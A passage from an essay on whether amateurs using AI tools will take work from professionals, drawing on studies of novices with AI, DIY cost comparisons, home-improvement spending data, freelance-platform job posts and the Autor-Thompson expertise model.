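The scores are now out of date. Current models could very probably do the coding task alone, since it came with written rules for cleaning the data. Newer work suggests that the user's role has changed too, and that an amateur can make a strong model's results worse. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, consultants added something because the researchers had chosen problems that the model would get wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI beat novices without it on computer-based biology problems, but scored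 lower than the models alone on many of the benchmarks. One likely reason is that novices sometimes rejected answers that were better than their own.

### Data scientists writing marketing copy

Something similar happened when data scientists were the amateurs. For *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked employees of IG, a large British online trading company, to plan and then write an article for its website. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, 78 people took part. Twelve were web analysts, who write such articles as part of their job, and 26 were marketing specialists, who do related work. The other 40 were technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tools.

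Without AI, the web analysts were clearly the best at planning the article, which meant choosing keywords, headings and main points. With AI, the difference disappeared: web analysts averaged 4.12 out of 5, marketing specialists 4.18 and technology specialists 4.05. When they wrote the article with AI, the marketing specialists scored 3.92, almost the same as the web analysts' 3.96, but the technology specialists scored only 3.42. AI saved everyone time, cutting the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

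The technology specialists started with the same drafts as everyone else, and interviews suggest that their edits made the drafts worse. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes them editing the articles as if they were technical documentation. They removed what they saw as marketing spin, cut the text below the length that ranks well in search engines, and deleted the lines inviting readers to sign up or find out more. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. The marketing specialists rarely wrote web articles either, but they could tell which parts of a draft were useful.

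Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter that people working in a field they don't understand perform "at the baseline of the model", meaning they can catch blatant errors but can't improve the output beyond that. The edits suggest that some fell below that baseline and would have scored higher by submitting the draft unchanged. The graders used a scoring chart from IG's head of research, so the technology specialists may have lost marks for breaking conventions that customers don't care about. But knowing an employer's conventions is part of most jobs, and no one had explained these to the data scientists.

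The study had only twelve web analysts, some of them without AI, so it could easily have missed a real difference between them and the marketing specialists. The word "wall" also suggests a definite point beyond which AI stops helping, and a study of three groups in one company can't locate such a point. In an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Vendraminelli says that no technology can substitute for expertise. That claim goes well beyond what an experiment with one set of tools from 2024 can show, and Candelon and Bojinov themselves expect the wall to move as models improve.

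In the BCG study, too, consultants did best when they already knew something close to the work. Those who could already code came closer to the data scientists on every task, including the statistics task, which involved no coding. Sack and colleagues guess that learning to code teaches people to break a problem into parts that they can check separately, but it could equally be that people who learn to code tend to have studied some statistics. Even the consultants who had never coded knew what a clean table of sales figures looks like, because consultants routinely tidy data with simpler tools.

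*Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) appears to find the opposite. Its participants, academic researchers, said AI helped them most in the fields they knew least. One learned little from it about operations management, her main subject, but found it educational about labour economics. The two findings are compatible, because a beginner can gain more than an expert and still produce worse work. The researchers were also describing what they had learned, and nobody graded what they then produced. A beginner can benefit greatly from learning that a concept exists and what to search for.

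In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators, who keep organisations' computers and networks running, said that AI let them attempt more advanced tasks at the edge of their trade. One said that AI did "60 to 70%" of a task and that the remaining adjustments took expertise. An administrator can make those adjustments in an afternoon, but a marketing manager attempting the same job might not realise that they were necessary.

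### Patients who leave out the important symptom

An expert had already described the problem for the BCG consultants, which is another advantage that amateurs often lack. The instructions for the coding task specified what counted as junk and how to treat missing entries. In ordinary life, amateurs have to describe the problem themselves, even when they don't understand it.

A medical trial shows how much can go wrong at that stage. In a study led from Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne, Guy Parsons and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations. They asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

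When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models,
the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the models excel in medical exams, but that collaboration fails when real people ask them for advice.

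The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), which carried the publisher's press release, participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. In other cases, a model mentioned the right condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. The participants had all the necessary facts on the page but had difficulty working out which ones mattered. A doctor asks whether a headache came on suddenly, because a sudden one can mean bleeding around the brain. Someone who doesn't know this may type only that they have a bad headache.

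People acting out a written case may also try less hard than people who are ill, and real patients can recheck their own symptoms. But real patients have no page that lists the important facts. The models in the trial date from 2024, and a newer one that asked the questions a doctor would ask could recover much of the missing information without the patient learning any medicine. Bean and colleagues concluded that the models weren't ready for direct patient care, and that tests of a model alone, or with simulated patients, don't predict these problems.

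The manager in the discount example could make the same mistake by uploading the spending figures without mentioning that her staff hand-picked the customers. If the model's reply includes a question about how they chose, she still has to understand why the answer matters.

### AI instructions for manual work

There is much less evidence about AI and manual work, and none of the available studies observed amateurs repairing their own homes. Describing the problem is difficult here too. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) tests models on questions from online discussions, which are often messy and leave out important details. It warns that even small mistakes in repair advice can have serious technical and safety consequences, but it grades the advice without testing whether anyone could follow it.

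Users have less to describe if the AI system can see the object. *Guided Reality* (2025) presents an augmented-reality system, which displays computer graphics over the user's view of the real world. The system generates instructions for a physical task, chooses a suitable kind of picture for each step and places it where the user has to act. This addresses the problem in Autor's story, where the fuse box differs from the one in the video. *Guided Reality* reports that users had a better learning experience, which is encouraging but doesn't show that a novice's finished work would be safe.

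The closest thing to a trial of repair is *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), in which people received written requests for help after a robot had failed at something. Novices succeeded more often with requests written by an AI model than with human-written ones in all four tasks, one of which was hardware repair. When controlling a robot remotely, they succeeded 61% of the time with AI-written requests and 52% with human-written ones. In hardware repair, the median novice made one attempt at the connections with an AI-written request and four with a human-written one. The two kinds of request come from separate studies, so differences between the participants could explain some of the difference in results.

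Experts who received the AI-written requests did better than novices on every task, by 11 to 21 percentage points. When the task was to retrieve an object, experts succeeded 63% of the time and novices 41%. This supports a moderate version of Autor's claim about foundational expertise. Clear instructions seem to help people who lack it, contrary to his suggestion that tools are useless to them at best, but people who have it get more out of the same instructions. A novice who fails to retrieve an object can usually try again, but one who makes a mistake with a live electrical panel may not be able to, so a success rate that would be impressive for furniture assembly could be unacceptable for wiring.

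### Ciphers that historians had left unread

In autumn 2026, people with little knowledge of codebreaking began to solve historical ciphers that specialists had left unsolved for centuries, either because they had failed or because they weren't interested. The best-known case is a letter that Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, sent in 1809 to Marshal Marmont on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a picture of the letter and a single prompt. Six hours later he had the text, which described the positions of French and allied troops.

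Church told AFP that he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). He spent some evenings going over the result, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Tomokiyo says people using AI have cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

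Church is an amateur at codebreaking but knows AI well, which may have helped. The newer model only partly explains why the BCG consultants and the medical participants had no comparable success. Church's whole problem fitted into one picture, so he couldn't leave out an important detail by mistake. He could also recognise a correct answer. He told Live Science that the solution was "mechanically testable", because a wrong key has almost no chance of turning the symbols into coherent French that fits the history.

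A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with a different letter has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and nearly all of them turn a given message into gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to estimate the message length at which only one sensible reading should remain. English is so predictable that each extra letter eliminates roughly eight of every nine remaining wrong keys, so after about 28 letters only the right one should be left. A cipher with hundreds of symbols for syllables and whole words has many more possible keys and needs a longer message, but the principle is the same. A reader can therefore check a proposed key without knowing how anyone found it.

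That independence matters because even specialists can't always follow what the model did. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) discusses a German army Enigma message from July 1941 that GPT-6 Astra broke. The model seems to have found an announcement about related messages in a German archive. Frode Weierud, who researches the history of cryptology, confirmed that the model's archive references were correct but couldn't tell where it had obtained the files.

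Short ciphers are harder to check because they give a codebreaker far less text with which to rule out wrong readings. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a solution to a two-line numerical cipher from a 1653 book. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that it took 44 minutes and said that this fitted his view that AI is good at problems involving a lot of searching and testing. A reader soon posted a link to an attempted refutation. The person at Vals AI who set the task had told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers, and suspects that many old ciphers can't be verified quickly.

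Breen thinks the most important condition for using AI on a historical problem is a clear way to prove or disprove the answer, but one of his own examples lacks it. He asked GPT-6 Astra about *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee believed angels had dictated in code, and the model concluded that it was almost entirely nonsense syllables. Breen finds this convincing, partly because the man who relayed the angels' words to Dee was probably a charlatan. But there is no decoded text to check, and a real code that the model had failed to break might look much the same. Accepting the model's conclusion therefore takes a historian's judgment, which Church hardly needed for the letter to Marmont.

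The cipher cases are poor evidence about jobs. Church says historians had more important problems to solve and left many such letters unattended, so hardly anyone lost paid work. Still, a fellow codebreaker told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless," and Tomokiyo himself has "mixed feelings" about seeing difficult problems solved so easily.

Data analysis is usually hard to check, which makes it more like *Liber Loagaeth* than Napoleon's letter. *Who's the Leader?* (Bo, Zhuang and Kazemitabaar, 2025) studied beginners debugging machine-learning code, a task chosen because the results are hard to verify. Eight novice engineers worked on a faulty program with ChatGPT. Some directed the model, while others let it direct them, and the study found cases of both too much and too little trust in it. Eight people are too few to show which approach works better. A machine-learning program can run smoothly and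 still give bad predictions, so a novice gets no clear signal about when to stop trusting ChatGPT.

A second reader may not catch the error either. In an earlier experiment, consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem beyond its abilities. MIT Sloan reports that they were 13 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation than consultants without AI, and 24 points less likely if they had also received an overview of how to use GPT-4. Yet AI improved the arguments for their recommendations, so a manager who judged the work by its arguments would have been more inclined to accept a wrong answer.

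An amateur can sometimes turn a question that is hard to check into one that is easier to check. The shop's manager could offer the next discount to customers chosen at random and compare their average spending with everyone else's. With enough customers, the difference would be a fair estimate of the discount's effect, and she could understand why without knowing the corrections that the first analysis needed. An AI system could suggest this if she asked before the sale, but people usually ask afterwards, when the staff have already chosen who got the discount.

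## When customers do the work themselves instead of hiring

A customer who could do a passable job with AI still has to decide whether to do it. People pay professionals for work they could do themselves, such as cleaning and painting, and some insist on doing jobs they would be wiser to leave alone. How much work a trade loses therefore depends on both what amateurs can do and what the alternatives cost.

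### The cost of doing it yourself

Doing a job yourself is cheaper than hiring someone when

Doing a job themselves makes economic sense for customers when it costs less than hiring a professional. The cost of doing it themselves is the value of the hours they spend, plus tools, plus the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of failure. The cost of hiring is the professional's price plus the cost of finding and waiting for one.

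"Tools" includes materials here, and the chance of failure means the amateur's extra risk compared with a professional's.

The first term owes most to the American economist Gary Becker, whose *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965) treats a household as a small factory that combines purchased goods with its members' time to make things they want, such as a meal. If the goods cost *g*, the work takes *t* hours and an hour is worth *w*, the meal's full price is *g* + *tw*. A pay rise increases *w*, so things that are slow to make at home become more expensive to make there, even if shop prices stay the same. But the wage is only a rough guide to *w*. An office worker on a fixed salary usually can't earn more by working on a free Saturday, and someone who enjoys tiling may count the hours as a benefit.

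In an invented example, the homeowner values an hour at $30 and the manager who wants a sales dashboard values hers at $50.

| | Dripping tap | Electrical panel | Sales dashboard | Dashboard with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours × value | 1.5 × $30 = $45 | 20 × $30 = $600 | 60 × $50 = $3,000 | 8 × $50 = $400 |
| Tools and materials | $15 | $700 | $500 | $50 |
| Chance × cost of failure | 10% × $150 = $15 | 10% × $50,000 = $5,000 | 30% × $4,000 = $1,200 | 30% × $4,000 = $1,200 |
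| **Doing it yourself** | **$75** | **$6,300** | **$4,700** | **$1,650** |
| Professional's price | $150 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Finding and waiting | $30 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Hiring** | **$180** | **$3,200** | **$4,000** | **$4,000** |

AI makes little difference when a homeowner was already going to fix the tap without calling a plumber. It might save half an hour of reading.

For the panel, the risk of fire or injury outweighs everything else, and hiring would be cheaper even if the homeowner's time were free. AI would have to cut the chance of failure from 10% to below 4% to change that. Advice based on a photograph of the panel might reduce the risk that much, but saving him a few hours of study would not.

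The dashboard is different because most of its cost is the manager's time. In the example, AI cuts 60 hours to 8 without improving reliability, and doing the work herself becomes much cheaper than hiring. Hiring would make sense again only if the chance of failure reached 89%. A higher cost of failure could also make hiring the better choice. If the dashboard guided a decision where a mistake would cost $20,000, the expected cost of failure alone would be $6,000. But the manager relies on her own estimate of the chance of failure, and a study by Fernandes and colleagues suggests that it may be too low. Participants overrated their scores on logic problems they had solved with AI.

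As with Pike's inventory tool, a freelancer loses a sale only if the manager would otherwise have hired one. If the dashboard is worth $2,500 to her company, she would not have paid $4,000 for it, so AI gives her a dashboard she would otherwise have gone without. If it is worth $6,000, she would have hired someone, and a freelancer loses $3,000.

Freelancers can earn less even when the manager still hires one. Before AI, the manager would have paid up to $3,700, because doing the work herself would have cost $4,700 and finding and waiting for a freelancer cost $1,000. With AI, she would pay at most $650. A freelancer who also uses AI may work fast enough to profit at that price, but the pay is still lower because the manager could now do the work herself for less.

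### Drills and washing machines

The British sociologist Jonathan Gershuny applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *After Industrial Society?* (1978). He pointed out that households were often buying washing machines instead of laundry services, cars instead of train tickets, and televisions instead of evenings at the cinema. Machines kept getting cheaper to make, while rising wages made other people's labour more expensive. He called the result a self-service economy. Many of his contemporaries had instead expected richer societies to spend ever more on services and to employ most people in providing them.

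The history of laundry makes the home-repair comparison less reassuring. In 1900, hundreds of thousands of American women earned money by washing other households' clothes, and the occupation later almost disappeared. Dry cleaners survived, partly by taking clothes that a washing machine would ruin. Since amateurs with machines can displace skilled workers, anyone who draws reassurance from home repair needs to explain why using AI is more like using a drill than a washing machine.

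Some tools, like a drill, speed up a person who still has to know how to do the job, while others, like a washing machine, do the job themselves. AI is closer to a washing machine for the dashboard and closer to a drill for the electrical panel, where it arguably helps less than a drill because it does none of the physical work. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found a similar divide across the American economy. He had an AI model score about 19,000 work tasks on features that should make them easier or harder to automate, such as how much data exists about them and how much tacit knowledge they take. Construction and maintenance were among the least exposed occupations, and management, science and technology were among the most. The scores are theoretical predictions of whether a machine could do the work, and they don't measure whether a customer would stop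 hiring.

### What the paint roller and plastic pipe changed

New tools and materials have made home repair much easier for amateurs. The paint roller and water-based paint became popular in the 1940s and 1950s, and they let an amateur cover a wall quickly without leaving brush marks, then clean up in the sink. Plumbers used to join cast-iron drainpipes by packing the joint with fibre and pouring in molten lead, but an amateur can join plastic pipe with a saw and a tin of solvent cement.

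Unions resisted both paint rollers and plastic pipe. William Haber and Harold Levinson, in *Labor Relations and Productivity in the Building Trades* (1956), described local painters' unions that restricted rollers and spray guns, tools that reduced the hours needed to paint a wall. Plumbers' unions opposed plastic pipe in several parts of the United States, often by supporting building codes that excluded it. Their stated health concerns, including fumes from the pipe cement, may have been sincere.

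A union rule against rollers could backfire because it bound union painters but not their customers. Suppose an amateur takes ten hours to paint a room with a brush and five with a roller, and a painter takes six and three. The amateur values an hour at $30 and the painter charges $40. Leaving out paint and the other costs, the choice looks like this:

| | Amateur's time | Painter's price | Cheaper choice |
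|---|---|---|---|
| Both use brushes | $300 | $240 | Hire |
| Both use rollers | $150 | $120 | Hire |
| Only the amateur uses a roller | $150 | $240 | Do it yourself |

If the customer and the painter both use rollers, the painter keeps the job but sells three hours of work instead of six. A painter who refuses the roller to protect those six hours loses the whole job. Painters now routinely use rollers. The example also shows why customers can keep hiring professionals even when a tool saves amateurs a lot of time, provided that it saves professionals the same proportion. Whether AI does so varies by task, and in the consultants' experiment the data scientists worked without it.

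### Two decades of home-improvement spending

American spending data show no general move towards amateur work in recent decades. According to Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *Improving America's Housing 2025* (2025), homeowners' DIY projects accounted for about a quarter of spending on home improvements in the mid-2000s but only 15.9% in 2023, the lowest share on record. YouTube started in 2005, so the fall covers nearly the whole period in which how-to videos have been freely available. Owners spent $64 billion on DIY improvements in 2023 and $340 billion on professional ones. (Pike's figure of $775 billion for the DIY market exceeds the $609 billion that Americans spent that year on all home improvement and repair, professional work included, so it must cover other countries or a much wider range of products.)

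The DIY share counts only materials, while the professional share also includes labour, overheads and profit. If materials make up half of a typical contractor's bill, professionals would have charged $128 billion for the work amateurs did, and the amateurs' share of all improvements would be about 27%. When contractors raise their prices, the DIY share falls even if nobody changes their behaviour. Videos probably helped most with routine maintenance, such as fixing a dripping tap, but the share covers only improvements, such as new kitchens and roofs.

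To explain the decline in DIY, the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies points to homeowners who are older, wealthier and less likely to move, and to ageing houses that need new roofs, wiring and plumbing. Owners under 35 spent 24% of their improvement budgets on DIY in 2023, compared with less than 12% for those aged 65 and over. Wealthier people can more easily pay to save time, and older people may face more danger on a ladder. Early in the pandemic, when many people were stuck at home, DIY spending grew twice as fast as professional spending, then fell back as they resumed their routines. Becker's theory would predict this pattern, although some households presumably also didn't want a contractor in the house.

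The building trades did keep their work while amateurs bought drills, as the comparison assumes, but much of the reason seems to be who owned the houses and what the houses needed. Those causes have no obvious equivalent in data analysis, where, for example, having older customers doesn't make a marketing manager less able to ask an AI system for a chart.

A newer survey suggests that owners and contractors are splitting the work on more jobs. *Key Homeowner and Contractor Trends in Q1 2026* (2026), by HIRI, an American research group for the home-improvement industry, compares projects in that quarter with those a year earlier.

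| Who did the work | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner alone, or with unpaid help | 48% | 39% |
| Homeowner and contractor | 26% | 46% |
| Contractor alone | 26% | 15% |

HIRI presents this as a decline in pure DIY. Contractors took part in a larger share of projects (61%, up from 52%), but so did homeowners (85%, up from 74%), and contractors did a much smaller share alone. If owners now do the demolition and painting while an electrician does the wiring, the electrician loses little, but a general contractor who used to charge for the whole job may lose a lot. The change is also large for a single year, so a difference in who answered the survey could explain part of it. But HIRI's *2025 Annual Report on U.S. Homeowner Project Activity* (2026) finds the same shift from pure DIY towards hiring and mixed projects over all of 2025.

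### How homeowners use AI

The trade press reports that AI has already changed how people hire contractors. Morrison writes in *How AI Wrecked Remodeling* (2026) that homeowners now use AI to price projects, design them and vet contractors before they call anyone. Morrison adds in *How AI is Forcing Home Improvement to Get Honest About Pricing* (2026) that Google, AI agents and frustrated homeowners filter out contractors who won't discuss costs online.

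Survey estimates of how many homeowners use AI for home projects vary widely. In a June 2026 survey of 3,149 renovating homeowners by Houzz, a home-renovation website, 22% had used AI for their project, according to KBB's *Houzz Survey Finds AI Adoption Soars Among Construction and Design Pros* (2026). A survey covered by the Manchester Times similarly found nearly one in four, up from 9% the year before. But Acorn Finance's *2026 State of AI & Homeownership Report* (2026) puts the share at 71% of 1,000 homeowners.

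Part of the gap comes from the question, since Acorn Finance asked about any home-related use of AI and counted people who only planned to use it. Its sample may also have been unusually keen on AI. It reports that 46% of homeowners engage with AI every day, whereas Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults use AI chatbots at all. (Acorn Finance may have included other kinds of AI.) People who register on Houzz, a site full of designers and contractors, are probably more inclined than most to hire one, which would bias its results in the other direction.

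The disagreement is greatest on prices. Among the AI users in the Houzz survey, 64% used it for ideas and 58% to visualise the result, but 24% used it for budgeting, 10% for permits and 6% to understand contracts. About 5% of all the renovating homeowners therefore used AI for a budget. Acorn Finance, however, says 52% have used it to check a contractor's estimate. Most renovators in the Houzz survey hadn't used AI for their project, and those who had mainly wanted ideas, though Morrison's description may fit some contractors' customers.

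For repairs, homeowners use AI more for diagnosis and advice. The Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *2 in 5 Homeowners Turn to AI for Home Repair Advice* summarises a survey by the company Guardian Service, in which a third said they commonly asked AI about appliance repair and a quarter about plumbing. They were generally more cautious where failure would be worse, as electrical work was the job on which the most people (42%) distrusted AI. Of those who had asked for advice, 17% followed it fully and 74% followed part of it. Of those who followed at least some, 44% said they saved money. They may have saved it by not hiring a contractor, but also by buying a cheaper part or doing a repair they would have attempted anyway.

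AI can also make hiring easier. In the survey in the Manchester Times, 30% of homeowners said that finding a trustworthy contractor was a barrier to renovating, while 24% named the cost. If AI helps them compare contractors and understand quotes, some people who would have done the work themselves or put it off will hire. Professionals could then gain customers but lose some of their power to charge high prices. The Houzz surveys show little sign of people giving up on professionals. In the AI survey, 80% of homeowners hired one. TileLetter reports that in Houzz's annual renovation study 91% did, with 41% hiring an electrician and 36% a plumber.

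### Data analysis without the data team

Inside a company, a manager who wants an analysis often can't hire anyone to do it. She has to ask the data team and wait, so the delay can matter more than the price. Self-service software let managers make dashboards without waiting, and automated machine learning (AutoML) was meant to let them do the same with predictive models. An AutoML system tries many kinds of model on a table of data and keeps those that predict best.

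Anamaria Crisan and Brittany Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 people from organisations of different sizes about automated machine learning (AutoML) for *Fits and Starts* (2021). Companies were interested in AutoML where skilled data workers were scarce, which suggests that if non-specialists hadn't built a model, there would often have been none. People with different levels of expertise wanted the software to do different amounts of the work. Speed also conflicted with human oversight, because checking every step takes up much of the time that automation saves, but a user who checks nothing can't tell whether to trust the model. Charts of what the system had done often balanced the two poorly.

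AutoML also left most of the work to the amateur. Suppose a project takes 40 hours to find, clean and join the data, 20 to build a model and 20 to check that the result makes sense. Software that cuts model-building to 2 hours reduces the total from 80 hours to 62. That helps a data scientist who does this every month, but a marketing manager who doesn't know how to join two tables still can't prepare the data.

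Language models help with the early steps of an analysis. In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a tool, first called Code Interpreter, that let the model write and run code on a spreadsheet they uploaded. AI also helped the BCG consultants most with cleaning and joining files, and an AI agent can now go through all the steps in one run. If preparation falls from 40 hours to 5, the project takes 27 hours, including 20 hours of checking. The manager will be tempted to skip the checking, particularly if she doesn't know how to do it. The analysis then seems to take only 7 hours, but skipping the checking also raises the chance of failure, which she may not take into account.

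Whether the data team loses work depends at first on how long its queue is. A team that receives 100 requests a year and can handle 60 will stay busy until managers take over more than 40. Managers will probably start with simple requests, including some that the team would have done, so the team can turn to harder ones that used to wait. Once the queue is gone, every further request that managers handle themselves leaves the team with less to do. A consultancy or freelancer who charges by the project has no such queue and would notice the loss sooner.

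### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Online freelance platforms provide the clearest evidence of lost sales. A customer who posts a job there is probably willing to pay for it, and the platform records the number of posts. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Özge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, uses these records from a leading platform for July 2021 to July 2023. It compares posts for work that ChatGPT could do, such as writing and coding, with posts for work that relied more on manual effort, such as video and audio services. This is the difference-in-differences method from the discount example, with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in place of the discount.

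*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) summarises research which found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% within eight months, relative to the comparison group. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Posts for writing fell most, by about 30%, compared with about 21% for software, website and app development.

Posts for software work might have fallen behind even without ChatGPT, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back. But Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that posts fell more in the kinds of work where Google searches about using ChatGPT had been more common, which a general slump in technology wouldn't explain. The remaining posts were for more complex jobs and offered higher pay, but more freelancers competed for each one.

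Ole Teutloff, Johanna Einsiedler and colleagues sorted more than three million job posts into 116 groups of skills for *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025). Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50% relative to the earlier trend. The fall was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%, and demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

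Amateurs apparently did start with the short jobs here, which fits the first premise of the reassuring argument, that they take only small jobs. But customers had been paying freelancers for these jobs, and a translator who lives on two-week assignments has no larger jobs to fall back on.

In a 2024 study of ChatGPT's short-term effects, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed individual freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms. Schaal reports that freelancers in the most affected occupations received 2% fewer orders and earned 5% less, which implies that average pay per order fell by about 3%. These losses are much smaller than the 21% fall in posts, but the two studies measured different things. If some freelancers leave a platform, those who stay can keep most of their orders even though the total has dropped. Hui, Reshef and Zhou also found signs that top freelancers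 lost more than others, which is some evidence against the view that amateurs with AI threaten only mediocre professionals.

None of these studies observed what customers did instead of posting a job. Some presumably wrote the text themselves with ChatGPT. Others may have given the work to an employee, or to a freelancer they already knew who now worked faster. Only the first group did the work themselves, though the platform lost a paid job in every case. The studies also cover only the first months of ChatGPT, which was far weaker at coding than current models. And freelance platforms specialise in small, well-defined pieces of work for strangers, which are easier to hand to AI than a job inside a company. The studies' percentages therefore don't carry over directly to employed writers or programmers.

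Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, and sixteen said it was replacing freelance work. Israt Jahan, who does social media marketing and search engine optimisation, said that clients offered less than she asked and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Whether or not they could, believing it was enough for them to offer less, and a freelancer who can't tell whether a client is bluffing may accept the lower price.

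Lower prices had other causes besides AI. Sajjad Hossain said that freelancers he knew once had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but that people now charged one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Only three of the 30 freelancers interviewed described price pressure directly. Most of the 30 were students, and Hasan heard about the clients only from the freelancers. The interviews show how customers can use AI to push down a freelancer's price, but not how often they do it.

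Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer, described clients who build 60 or 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. These are the customers jsr6720 was looking forward to. But if a client builds 65% of what would once have been a $10,000 project and pays in proportion for the rest, the developer earns $3,500. Even if the remaining work is hard enough to cost twice that, the developer earns $7,000 from a client who would otherwise have paid $10,000. The developer comes out ahead only if enough of these projects come from people who would never have started without AI.

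## When tools let less-trained workers compete for the same jobs

A manager who builds her own sales dashboard takes at most one sale away from freelancers. If she sold dashboards full-time to the customers who now hire freelancers, and each took her eight hours to build, she could make about 200 a year.

Many of the reasons homeowners hire a tradesperson instead of doing the work themselves do not protect the trade from less-trained workers who use these tools. Homeowners who hire to save time or stay off ladders have no reason to turn down a newcomer who does the job competently for less than their usual contractor.

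Less-trained workers entering a trade can also harm trained workers in ways that job counts don't show. Customers who do the work themselves reduce the amount of paid work, but newcomers can lower prices and attract more customers. The trade may then employ more people than ever while those who trained for it earn much less. "One worker's automation is another's augmentation" is other economists' summary of the two sides, quoted in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026).

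### Why it matters which tasks the tool takes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models when a tool opens a job to newcomers. (Autor is the economist from the fuse box example, and Neil Thompson, also at MIT, studies the economics of computing.) The model ranks tasks by the expertise they require, and a worker can do every task up to her own level and none above it.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks that the same person has to do. Autor and Thompson give the example of expense claims, which a professional can't easily hand to someone else because only she knows why she spent the money. Workers can therefore enter an occupation only if they can do its hardest task, and they choose the best-paid occupation they can enter.

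When a machine takes over one task in a job, workers have time to get more done on the others. They also no longer need the skill for that task. If it was the hardest part of the job, people who previously couldn't do the job now can.

In an invented example, analysts in one city produce sales forecasts. Each forecast takes half an hour of cleaning data and half an hour of building a model. Of the 400 people who can clean the data, only 100 can also build the model. The other 300 earn $20 an hour elsewhere. Customers would buy 100 forecasts an hour at $50 each, 200 at $31.50 or 800 at $12.50. AI is free to use, and analysts keep whatever customers pay.

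| | Before AI | AI cleans the data | AI builds the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can do the job | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Forecasts per person per hour | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecasts sold per hour | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| Price of a forecast | $50 | $31.50 | $12.50 |
| **Hourly pay** | **$50** | **$63** | **$25** |

Either tool does half of the analyst's work, so a measure of how much of the job AI can do would be the same for both. But the tool that builds the model halves analysts' pay, while the other raises it by about a quarter. The model-building tool also quadruples employment, and each newcomer gains $5 an hour while each original analyst loses $25.

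In Autor and Thompson's formal model, automation moves from the simplest tasks to the hardest. Pay in an occupation rises as machines approach its hardest task, because each worker produces more. When machines can do that task too, pay drops all at once to the level of jobs that anyone can do. If the model is right, a programmer can't safely assume that the next tool will raise her pay just because every earlier one did.

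These results depend on customers buying a lot more when the price falls. If customers would pay only $20 per forecast for 200 forecasts, a tool that cleaned the data would cut analysts' pay to $40 even if no newcomers joined them. The model also assumes that everyone who can do the remaining tasks does them equally well, which favours newcomers.

The model also has the weakness of measuring all skill on a single scale. IG's data scientists had plenty of expertise, but they made AI-drafted marketing articles worse. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, instead give each worker separate skills for separate tasks. When AI takes over one task, skill at the remaining tasks matters more, so two people in the same job can fare very differently. A data scientist who explains results well might gain from a tool that hurts a colleague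 who only builds models. Freund and Mann estimate that moderate exposure to AI helps workers on average and high exposure harms them, and that social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson's main example compares two office jobs that computers changed a great deal. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's job, and left the clerk to work out why two sets of figures disagreed. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, and left inventory clerks mostly counting and stocking. Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

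| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
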